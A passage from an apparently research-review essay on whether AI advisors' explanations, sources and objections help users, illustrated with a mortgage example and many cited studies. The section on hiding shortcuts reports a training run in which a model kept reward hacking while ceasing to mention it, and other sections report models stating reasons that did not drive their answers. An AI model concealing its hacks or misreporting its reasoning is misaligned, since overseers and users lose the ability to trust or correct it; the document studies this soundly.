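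Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. But the bottom row suggests that, with an advisor that is usually right, explanations would have done about as well as sources just by making people agree more. A company that tests explanations only on questions its model handles well could easily mistake this extra agreement for an improvement in users' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

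The result for sources probably shows them at their best, since the researchers found that the sources were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. People were right 60.1% of the time when they clicked and 49.2% when they did not, though careful people may be more likely both to click and to be right. Some participants said that just having links made an answer more credible.

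Participants also said they were less likely to ask a follow-up question when an answer came with an explanation. For right answers, they put the likelihood at 71.4% without an explanation and 28.2% with one. For wrong answers, the figures were 65.3% and 27.6%. This could be a problem for an advisor that mentions the main objection only when the user asks.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. With only three such explanations, the questions may account for part of the difference. But if the effect is real, training a model to write more consistent explanations without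 making its answers more accurate will remove one of the few warnings that users notice.

People notice contradictions and invented details in an AI's reasoning more often than missing steps. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an AI's moral judgement about a scene, together with its reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Some of the texts contained errors that the researchers had inserted. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of texts with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those that skipped an important premise or step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound texts, so they actually noticed omissions less often than the 39.4% suggests. Confident wording, such as "it is evident that", made people less likely to report errors but did not detectably change how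 much they agreed with or trusted the AI.

These participants had a direct question to prompt them, but a mortgage owner would not. An advisor that gives two good reasons for fixing a mortgage rate but leaves out the early repayment charge has made the kind of error readers are least likely to catch. The omissions in the experiment were missing steps rather than objections, but a missing objection is probably no easier to notice.

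### The LSAT experiment

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more encouraging result. Participants each answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six. An LSAT question has several options, so people who rejected a wrong answer still had to find the right one.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
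|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the model's explanations were the only group to beat the model's accuracy of 60%. They were 24 points more accurate than people who saw only the answer. About 16 of those points came from accepting more of the right answers, and about 8 from correcting more of the wrong ones. Unlike in most of the results above, part of the gain came from people getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they still failed to correct more than half of the model's errors.

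The experiment was small, with 80 university students in science and engineering, 20 in each group, and the researchers did not calculate in advance how many participants they needed. The correction rates of 47.5% and 27.5% are 38 and 22 corrections out of 80 chances each. The group with the model's explanations was significantly more accurate than every other group (p < .001), so luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but small studies that find large effects tend to overstate them. The evidence on corrections is weaker because the paper gives the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy, probably by mistake, and reports comparisons between individual groups only for accuracy.

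Bansal and colleagues had also used LSAT questions and found no gain from explanations. They compared explanations with an answer plus a confidence score, not with an answer alone, but this difference probably does not explain the conflict, since the students who saw probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answer.

The content of the explanations is a more likely reason. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from the earlier study, and the model's explanations beat them by 17 points. Bansal's team had written an expert explanation of at most two sentences for every option, right or wrong, in the same style, so a reader could learn little about whether an answer was right from how good its explanation was. But when a model argues at length for a wrong answer to a logic question, the argument must contain an error, and the reader has all the text needed to find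 it. The model's explanations may also simply have taught students how to solve the problem. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities, and it also used a stronger model and a different kind of participant from the earlier one.

Cohen and colleagues ran two further studies with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one, with 100 participants, explanations gave no significant gain over the answer alone, and people who saw a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its errors. In the other, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

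The researchers suggest that results differed between tasks partly because words are a poor way to describe shapes. The puzzle studies also used an older language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, most of these results would fit a pattern in which reasons help people who can check them. A reader of Theta's paragraph about lungs could check it for contradictions but could not work out the water content of a lung. The mortgage owner can check the claim about the budget against a bank statement, but would have to find the contract to check whether the loan is transferable.

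### Reasons that appeal to the user's values

People also judge reasons by whether they share the values behind them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people fill in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisors. One dilemma was whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For someone who ranked close relationships above achievement, the advisors might reply as follows:

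- Keep the family time, because being there is how you care for your children.
- Keep the family time, because saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer later.
- Take the promotion, because the money is how you will care for your children in the long run.

When asked which advisor they would want to consult about a similar decision, people most often chose the one that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision, as in the last reply. It was chosen 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the advisor that matched both their values and their decision (p = .006) and 29% for the advisor that matched only their decision (p = .002). Choosing at random would give each advisor 33%, so the preference is modest.

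Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative if it rests on something they care about. But the "opposite" decision was opposite to the one the questionnaire implied, which may not be the one the person would have made. Participants tended to rank concern for others above self-interest, and the preference was stronger in dilemmas that set the two against each other. In those dilemmas, the advisor that shared their values but not their decision gave an unselfish reason to do the self-interested thing. Some people may have liked it because it made the self-interested choice feel acceptable.

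The preference weakened when people chose among the same advisors for new tasks without seeing what each would say. They chose which advisor to consult, which to let draft a message and which to let act for them, in situations such as answering an apology or screening job candidates. The balance shifted by 12.9 points from the advisor that matched only their values towards the one that matched both their values and their decision (p = .001), and no advisor was a clear favourite. People declined all three advisors in 12% of choices about whom to consult and 38% of choices about whom to let act. The tasks were hypothetical, and the study did not measure whether the advice improved people's decisions.

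## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones, and how to check them

A reason can fit the user's values and agree with their bank statement, yet have played no part in producing the advice. When a homeowner asks an AI mortgage advisor why it recommended a fixed rate, the language model generates a plausible continuation of the conversation, which now includes its own recommendation. Nothing in this process makes it check what produced that recommendation, and it could probably have given fluent reasons for a variable rate too.

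Researchers call a model's account of its own answer a self-explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that self-explanations are unlikely to be real introspection, because the model writes them by the same process as its answers and has no extra information about how that process went. Getting the model to write its reasoning before it answers helps somewhat, because the answer can then depend on that reasoning. But the written reasoning may still leave out something that influenced the answer, such as a hint that the owner already wanted a repair.

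Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether an explanation seems coherent to a reader) and utility (whether it helps people do what they want to do). Readers can judge plausibility themselves, and an experiment on users can measure utility, but testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the model.

### Changing the facts and asking again

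The usual test changes one input and runs the model again. For the mortgage it would go like this:

1. Save the question, the answer and the reasons. Suppose the advisor says "fix" because a likely rise of £300 a month is more than the household's £250 of spare income, and adds that it would otherwise have suggested a variable rate.
2. Write down what this implies for a different household. With £1,500 to spare, the advice should change to "variable".
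3. Change only that figure and ask again in a new conversation. Repeat this several times, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs.
4. Restore the figure, and remove something the advisor did not cite, such as the owner's remark that a friend has just fixed. The advice should stay the same.

An advisor whose stated reasons were not the real ones might produce results like these:

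| Version of the question | What the stated reasons imply | Runs that say "fix" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Fix | 18 of 20 |
| Spare income raised to £1,500 | Variable | 17 of 20 |
| Friend's remark removed | Fix | 6 of 20 |

In this invented case, the budget made almost no difference and the friend's remark made a large one.

Real cases are often harder to interpret. The advisor in the original example gave two reasons for fixing, the tight budget and the low price of the fixed deal. If either is enough by itself, the advisor could still recommend fixing after the budget constraint is removed, even if it had stated its reasons faithfully. The tester therefore has to ask which reasons the advice depends on, or remove both. Replacing the budget figure is also more informative than deleting it, because without a figure the model may assume a typical household. If the advice changes as predicted,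 this shows that the budget influences the answer, but not that the model reasoned about it the way it described.

*From Plausible to Actionable* goes further and argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. One objection is that the tests treat a single run as definitive even though the output varies between runs. Another is that asking for an explanation can change the answer. Testers can account for the variation by repeating runs, and can avoid much of the second problem by asking for reasons only after the model has answered.

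### What the tests have found

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave, and explained its answers. The researchers then paired each case with a second one from the same dataset, differing in at most two features. Five other language models tried to predict the tested model's answer to the second case, with and without seeing its explanation for the first. If the explanation gives the model's real criteria, it should make the second answer easier to predict.

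They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

share of possible gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the predictors were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, they gained 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The actual results ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. Self-explanations therefore contain information about how a model decides, but even with the best ones, predictors still made almost two thirds of their original errors.

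A model's own explanations also helped the predictors more than explanations by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is the best evidence that a self-explanation is more than an outsider's guess, and it suggests that models can put some knowledge of themselves into words.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, and explained that with equal numbers it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

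Mayne and colleagues found little sign overall that models hide their biases. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common if the second person's level of education differed, but no more common if their sex, race or age did. They conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant information.

Choosing a mortgage means trading off features such as price, security and flexibility. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied choices of this kind. Language models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers fitted a statistical model to earlier choices to estimate the weight each language model gave to each attribute. An attribute's contribution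 to a choice is then

contribution = weight × difference between the two options

and the attribute with the largest contribution is the inferred driver of the choice. The statistical model predicted 80.4% of new choices correctly, so the language models were not choosing at random. But the attribute they named matched the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time.

That figure makes the language models look somewhat worse than they were. The inferred driver always supports the predicted choice, and the prediction was wrong about a fifth of the time. In those cases, a language model that gave a sensible reason for its actual choice could not match the inferred driver. In other mismatches, the top two attributes were nearly tied. When the researchers used the actual choices instead, disagreement was 42.0% in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest and 11.0% in the quarter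 where they were furthest apart.

Freedman and Toni also removed attributes in 314 cases where the named attribute and the inferred driver differed. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute. The stated reason was therefore often a real influence, but not the main one. In the mortgage case, an advisor would be doing the same if it cited the budget but gave more weight to the low price of the fixed deal.

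Results were worse on a more technical task, deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested three models on ten datasets and found that self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful. When asked how they had worked out which details mattered, different models described largely inconsistent procedures.

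### Asking what would change the answer

The owner can ask the advisor, "What would make you recommend a variable rate?" instead of guessing which facts matter. If the advisor says "if you had £500 a month to spare", the owner can open a new conversation, change only that figure and see whether the advice changes. This takes two messages and requires no technical skill.

In 2025 a team also led by Mayne cast doubt on whether models can answer this question, in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that whether they can depends heavily on the model. They had ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families classify short texts, for example as positive or negative film reviews. Each model then tried to change its own verdict by editing the text as little as possible,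 and classified the edited version. Each doubling in model size raised the rate of successful edits by about 12 percentage points.

The trend cannot continue forever because the rate cannot exceed 100%. These models are also much weaker than the best current ones. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between size and faithfulness among the leading companies' models. They suggest that size matters little above a modest level of capability.

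Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to identify the key reasons for its verdict before making the edit. The edits became smaller and more often fell on the words that human annotators considered important, so they looked like better explanations, but they were less faithful because they changed the verdict less often. An advisor might have the same problem if it is designed to list its reasons before saying what would change its mind, because the second answer may simply follow from the list.

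### Training a model to hide its shortcuts

A company can also make written reasoning less faithful by training the model to produce reasoning that looks good. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that had penalised reward hacking when it appeared in the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

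Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model less likely to mention them.

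This was one small run, and it concerned shortcuts in training tasks rather than advice to users. But a company could easily do something similar to an advisor. Suppose reviewers mark the mortgage advisor down whenever its reasoning mentions that the lender earns more from fixed deals. The advisor might stop considering the lender's profit, or it might only stop mentioning it, and the reviewers would see the same reasoning either way. To tell the difference, they would have to vary the profit and see whether the advice changed.

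### Whether faithfulness matters to an advisor

An argument can be sound no matter how the advisor came up with it, and people accept this from human experts. An experienced broker may choose a deal by instinct and work out the reasons afterwards, and the client can still check those reasons and benefit from them.

This defence works best when the user can check every reason and nothing important is missing, which is rarely true of advice. The advisor has chosen a few considerations out of many, and the owner is relying on it to have weighed the rest fairly. If the lender's profit was the deciding factor, the owner would want to know that even if every stated reason were true.

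Unfaithful reasons also mislead people about what the advisor will do next. Suppose the owner gets a large pay rise and asks again, and the advisor still says "fix". An owner who believes it looks closely at spare income will take this as fresh advice for a household that can now afford higher payments. But if the advisor would have said "fix" on any income, the owner learns almost nothing from the second answer. Anyone who believed GPT-5.2's principle about not taking active measures would likewise have predicted the wrong choice in the next case.

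Teofili and colleagues point out that faithful reasons can show why a model made a mistake, which helps people correct it. If the advisor did rely on an outdated income figure, the owner can update the figure and get better advice, but if it only claimed to, the update won't change the advice.

Unfaithful reasons may do little harm in a single decision if the person making it can check them and has some idea of what else matters. They are a bigger problem for someone who uses the advisor regularly, and bigger still for a company or regulator responsible for thousands of its answers, because they have to judge how the advisor usually behaves as well as individual arguments.

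### Putting the evidence beside each reason

Most users will not run experiments on their advisor, but they may read a document if it is in front of them. The mortgage advisor could show the relevant clause of the contract next to its claim that the loan is transferable. The owner could then check whether the claim is true, though not whether the clause influenced the advice.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people never clicked on a source. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Show me the evidence* by placing the evidence inside the task. They gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, people saw an AI's verdict and its stated certainty, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. Some also saw reasons for the verdict, and others saw an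 explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain. Everyone then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened neither. Ordinary users would probably read less, because the researchers put the documents a click away and gave participants little to do besides check the claims.

Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 57% of those who saw reasons for the verdict and 55% of those who saw an explanation of the AI's certainty. Yet the explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdict:

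| What people saw with the evidence | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence helped people evaluate the AI whatever kind of explanation they saw. This is plausible, and some participants said they had spotted errors by comparing the explanation with the documents. But everyone had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done without it. Participants could also easily avoid a wrong verdict, without saying what was wrong with it, by choosing to do more research. Sun's thesis includes the same experiment, so that result there is not separate evidence.

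People who trusted the AI more tended to use the evidence less (*r* = −.29), so the users most likely to accept a bad answer may also be the least likely to check it. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants looked for other signs of quality, such as statistics. Users who can't see where evidence comes from may trust whichever passage has the most numbers, so an advisor that shows evidence should also name its source.

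### The reliance certificate

Evidence can settle whether a loan is transferable, but not whether this household should fix its interest rate. For questions like the second, which have no known right answer, *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes testing how far a recommendation holds up when the question changes. The paper calls the range of situations in which a recommendation has support its "epistemic warrant". Nobody can observe this range directly, so the paper estimates it with a "reliance certificate", which puts the recommendation through four sets of tests.

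| Test | In the mortgage case | Result if the advice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Ask again, word for word | No warrant |
| Reword it | Put "variable" before "fixed", or ask which is worse | No warrant |
| Narrow it | Add that the owner will move within two years | Conditional warrant |
| Widen or shift it | Ask about homeowners in general, or about landlords | Basic warrant |

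The first test that the recommendation fails decides the result, and a recommendation that passes them all gets "strong warrant". A result of "conditional warrant" can still be useful. The owner learns that "fix" is reasonable for the question as asked, but that a planned move could reverse it, so they should settle that point before signing. It can also be useful to learn that the recommendation changes when the question stays the same, because the two options may be close.

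A language model can start afresh each time it is asked a question, but a human broker who heard the same question ten times would remember the earlier answers, so this test would not work properly on a person. The main version of the certificate needs about 30 extra queries per recommendation, and another language model writes the variations.

Vardi and Sedoc ran the tests on seven models with 100 everyday choices, such as whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn. The number of recommendations with no warrant ranged from 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. A model's stated confidence was a poor substitute for the tests. Two models said they were 100% confident about whether a musician would do better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but changed their answers when the researchers repeated or reworded the question. Claude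 Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident in its choice between Spanish and Russian, but never changed it.

The researchers had no right answers to compare against, so they checked whether people agreed more on questions where the models' recommendations had stronger warrant. The correlation was positive for all seven models and statistically significant for six, with values between 0.37 and 0.59. This is encouraging, though people can agree and be wrong. Rewording the question added useful information for six of the seven models, but widening it added no significant information for any of them. An owner who wants a quick check could therefore swap the order of the options in a new conversation and skip the more elaborate tests.

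The pass mark is also strict, because a recommendation fails a test if the answer changes even once. If each of eight narrower questions had a 5% chance of reversing the answer by chance, a sound recommendation would fail about a third of the time. Testing fewer versions reduces this risk but makes it easier to miss a condition that matters. Vardi and Sedoc suggest that organisations let decision makers add their own variations. That would help here, since the owner is more likely than an automatic generator to think of a possible job abroad.

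Their study did not test whether seeing a certificate helps anyone decide better. The certificate also favors advice that stays the same, even if it does so for bad reasons. An advisor trained to sell fixed deals to everyone would earn strong warrant every time. The faithfulness test would catch this, because the advisor would still recommend a fixed deal after the tight budget it had cited was removed.

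## Finding the most important counterargument

Checking an advisor's reasons will not reveal what it left out. The mortgage advisor addressed this by warning the owner about the early repayment charge. To give such warnings reliably, a system has to generate a range of objections and choose the one that most weakens the recommendation.

### Asking the model for an objection

The simplest method is to tell a language model, "Give the strongest argument against your recommendation." The model will almost always produce a fluent objection, and sometimes that is all the owner needs. But the objection may be so easy to answer, such as the risk of forgetting the payment date, that it only makes the advice look well tested. It may be a generic caveat, for instance that everyone's circumstances differ. Or it may matter only to other people, such as a warning about overpayment limits when the owner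 has no money to overpay with.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, tested a closely related skill. They gave 11 language models passages from debates and online discussions and asked for critical questions, meaning questions whose answers could undermine the argument. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced useful questions about 57% of the time. The guidelines for rejecting a question describe much the same failures as above: the question could apply to any text, the text already answers it, or it criticises an argument the speaker never made. The scoring method probably missed some useful questions, and current models are much stronger than the ones tested.

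Newer models still often give generic arguments. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang et al., 2026) compared essays by models from five companies with essays that people had written for the same 195 New York Times debates. About 65% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3% of the models'. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping up basic hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. The models' supporting points also tended to be vaguer and more hedged than people's.

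Telling the models to vary their answers helped, but a typical model still missed about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. The five models' varied answers together covered 98% of the arguments that several people had made and 68% of those that only one person had made. These arguments came from essays rather than objections to advice, but the results suggest that an advisor would find the standard objections to a fixed rate more easily than an unusual one that applies to this owner.

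One improvement is to generate many objections and have a model pick the best. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* describes a system that won a competition on critical questions by having one model write candidate questions and another choose the three most useful.

 

Models can be poor judges of this, however. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked three models to label questions as useful or not, the models' agreement with human labels never exceeded 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two human annotators was 0.54. Kim, Chang and colleagues also found that all six automatic evaluators they tried preferred essays with common arguments to essays with unique ones. Common arguments may be common because they are good, and the study did not measure quality. The preference would most harm someone in an unusual situation, such as an owner whose employer is about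 to move abroad.

### What an objection can attack

A request for the strongest objection doesn't specify what the objection should target. In the argument graph of GroundWork, the editing system mentioned earlier, an objection can challenge a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim.

| Target | Objection to fixing the mortgage rate | What the owner has to do |
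|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | You may move within two years and pay a charge | Weigh it against the reasons for fixing |
| Premise | A large arrangement fee means the fixed deal costs far more, not slightly more | Check the fee |
| Step from premise to conclusion | Your savings would cover the higher payments, so a tight monthly budget is no reason to fix | Decide whether the reason still counts |

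The step is the easiest target to miss, because people often leave it unstated. Vink and colleagues illustrate this with a researcher who uses GroundWork to assess a redesigned cancer drug. GroundWork finds 16 pieces of evidence that the drug helps patients and four that it does not. But 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice, and in a large trial the patients who received the drug did no better. The weak point is the assumption that results in mice will carry over to people. None of the papers states this assumption, so GroundWork adds it to the graph and marks it as inferred. Before the trial, a search for evidence against the conclusion might have found very little, even though the assumption would have been just as open to challenge.

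Argumentation theorists have listed critical questions for common patterns of argument, and a system can apply these questions to each reason in turn. If someone argues that sunscreen is unnecessary in May because Dr Smith says so, the questions include whether Dr Smith is an expert in skin care, whether other experts agree, and what Dr Smith actually said. Calvo Figueras and Agerri report from their earlier work that these lists tend to cover different points from the ones language models generate, so a system could sensibly use both.

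### Weighing objections in a graph

Once a system has several objections, it needs a way to compare them. One option is a quantitative bipolar argumentation graph, in which each argument has a base strength between 0 and 1 and can support or attack other arguments. A fixed rule then adjusts each argument's strength to account for the arguments that support or attack it.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use a rule called DF-QuAD. It first combines the strengths of all the arguments that support a claim, and does the same for those that attack it:

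combined strength = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…

Each extra argument closes part of the remaining gap to 1, so several moderate arguments can add up to a strong case. If *b* is the claim's base strength, *S* the combined support and *A* the combined attack, then

final strength = *b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*) if support is at least as strong as attack

final strength = *b* − *b*(*A* − *S*) if attack is stronger

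An argument that nothing supports or attacks keeps its base strength. The calculation starts with these and works towards the main claim.

Suppose "fix the rate" starts at a neutral 0.5. The tight budget supports it with a strength of 0.6 and the low price with 0.5. The possible move attacks it with a strength of 0.7, and the chance that rates fall with 0.2. Then

*S* = 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80

*A* = 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76

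final strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52

To find out how much an objection matters, the system removes it and repeats the calculation.

| Version of the graph | Combined attack | Strength of "fix" |
|---|---|---|
| Both objections | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Without the possible move | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Without the fall in rates | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Both objections, plus the reply that the loan is transferable | 0.48 | 0.66 |

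Removing the objection about a possible move makes by far the bigger difference, so that is the one to show the owner. In the last row, the advisor's rebuttal has a strength of 0.5 and cuts the strength of that objection from 0.7 to 0.35, which raises the claim to 0.66.

In this example the removal test adds nothing to the input numbers, because when objections attack the same claim directly, the strongest one always matters most. The test is more useful when objections attack different parts of the argument. Suppose the owner finds a large arrangement fee, which attacks the low-price reason with a strength of 0.9. The reason falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the claim falls from 0.52 to 0.43. Removing the fee objection would raise the claim by 0.09, but removing the objection about a possible move would raise it by 0.28. The fee objection is stronger but matters less because it weakens only one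 of the two reasons.

The system should choose the main objection before it applies its own rebuttals. If the rebuttal about transferring the loan had a strength of 0.8, the objection about moving would fall to 0.14, below the 0.2 for falling rates. An advisor that chose after applying the rebuttal would mention only falling rates, so the owner would have no reason to check whether the loan is transferable.

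DF-QuAD graphs also don't represent the step from a reason to the claim separately. An objection to that step, such as the one about savings, has to be entered as an attack on the whole reason, even though the fact behind the reason is true.

### Where the strengths come from

The rule gives exact results from imprecise numbers. If the possible move had a strength of 0.75 instead of 0.7, the claim would score exactly 0.5, and a higher strength for the move would turn the recommendation against fixing. Nobody could defend 0.7 over 0.8 with much confidence. The choice of main objection is much less sensitive to this number, since the possible move ranks first at any strength above 0.2. A graph like this may therefore be better for identifying the main objection than for deciding whether to fix.

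The 0.7 is also ambiguous, because Freedman and colleagues ask a language model for one percentage that covers both whether an argument is true and how well it supports or refutes the claim. An unlikely move with a huge charge could get the same score as a likely move with a small charge, though the owner would prepare for them differently.

Their system, an "argumentative language model", judges whether a statement is true. The model writes one argument for the statement and one against it, omitting either if it finds no convincing argument. It then scores each argument, and DF-QuAD calculates the result from the scores. A deeper version adds an argument for and an argument against each of those two. The statement's starting score can be a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments affect the result, or the model's estimate of how likely the statement is to be true.

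The researchers tested this on three sets of 500 statements, half of them true. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for the two most recent OpenAI models they used, with one argument on each side.

| Model and statements | Asked directly | Arguments only | Arguments plus the model's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 78% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, multi-step reasoning | 77% | 66% | 74% |
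| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 74% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 85% | 74% | 83% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method is about as accurate as existing ones and also gives faithful explanations, because a fixed rule derives the verdict from the arguments. But the method comes close to the accuracy of direct questioning only when it includes the model's own estimate. The model doesn't explain that estimate or how it scores the arguments. The graph faithfully shows how the scores produce the verdict, but not where the scores come from.

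*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) tests whether three other methods produce better scores than simply asking the model for them. Each of the three has the model answer ten times and measures how much the answers differ. Asking the model gave the most accurate verdicts in 25 of 36 set-ups and was not significantly worse than the best method in the other 11. It was the best of the four methods, but not necessarily a good one. With Llama 3.1, a small model, the arguments alone gave the right verdict only 57% to 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The study used small models and ran each set-up once.

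Users can at least correct a score they disagree with. In one example from Freedman and colleagues, the system wrongly judges a statement false. A user spots a fallacy in the argument against it and lowers that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changes the verdict to true. DF-QuAD guarantees that strengthening an argument in favour of a claim never weakens the claim, but the user can still be wrong. An owner who badly wants to fix could just as easily lower the score of the objection about moving.

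Users can also add objections that the model could not have known about. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a system recommends a drug because it suits the patient's condition. The doctor adds that this patient has another condition that makes the drug unsafe, which may change the recommendation. The paper leaves open whether inspecting and correcting such a graph would be faster than making the decision without it.

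### Testing which arguments matter

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around the removal test. Several copies of a language model act as experts and each propose an answer. They then argue for and against the answers, review each other's arguments, and reply to attacks on their own. Another copy, the orchestrator, gives every argument a base strength. The system removes each argument in turn and reports which removal changes the result most.

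Duplicate arguments can make this test misleading. Suppose the mortgage graph repeats the objection about moving as "you might relocate for work", also with a strength of 0.7. The claim's strength falls from 0.52 to 0.44, although the owner has learned nothing new. Removing either copy now raises it by only 0.08, whereas removing the single original raised it by 0.28, so the objection looks much less important. ARGORA therefore discards arguments whose wording is too similar to ones already in the graph. This would catch most paraphrases, but it could miss two objections that describe the same risk in very different words.

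With three experts, all running GPT-4o mini, ARGORA beat the best of four simpler methods on four of seven sets of questions, tied on one and did slightly worse on two. It gained most on questions about common misconceptions, scoring 88.2% against 82.6% for the best simpler method. When the experts disagreed, the argument graph usually corrected more answers than it made wrong. The simpler methods used at most three answers from the same model, while ARGORA's experts also wrote and reviewed further arguments, so some of the gain may come from these extra steps.

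In a separate test, ARGORA correctly labelled an invented report of a ransomware attack as fake and identified four inconsistencies in it, while two larger models labelled it real. But this was the only report in the test, so ARGORA may simply be more likely than the other models to label any report fake.

None of these results show whether an expert would consider the argument ARGORA ranks as most influential to be the most important. The removal test measures how much an argument affects the calculation, so if the orchestrator overrates a trivial objection, the test will rank it too highly. Jin and colleagues leave studies with human users to future work.

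GroundWork avoids this problem by not giving arguments numerical strengths. Users can set aside a piece of evidence and see whether the claim still has enough support, but a language model, rather than a formula, makes that judgement. In an example about a legal case, setting aside one official report removes half of the evidence for the claim.

Vink and colleagues showed GroundWork to four professionals, who considered the role of a piece of evidence separately from how much it should count. The lawyer looked at how recent a ruling was and how senior the court was, while the immunologist looked at whether a paper had passed peer review. An advisor could show details like these beside each objection and let the user decide how much the objection counts. The sessions were guided demonstrations, so they do not show whether GroundWork helps people make better decisions.

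GroundWork can also compare several claims against the same evidence and list first the evidence that best distinguishes between them, which helps with choosing an objection. Losing a job would be a serious problem for the owner, but it would make either kind of mortgage hard to pay, so it gives the owner little reason to prefer a variable rate. A graph built only around "fix" could still rank job loss as the main objection.

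### Choosing an objection for this user

The importance of an objection also depends on what the user cares about. In *Argumentation as a Framework for Interactive Explanations for Recommendations*, Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues describe a film recommender that calculates the strengths of its arguments from users' ratings. If it advises someone against *Breakfast at Tiffany's* and they object, it lists up to three of the strongest points against the film, such as a low predicted rating for romance. The user can then correct that rating, which changes later recommendations.

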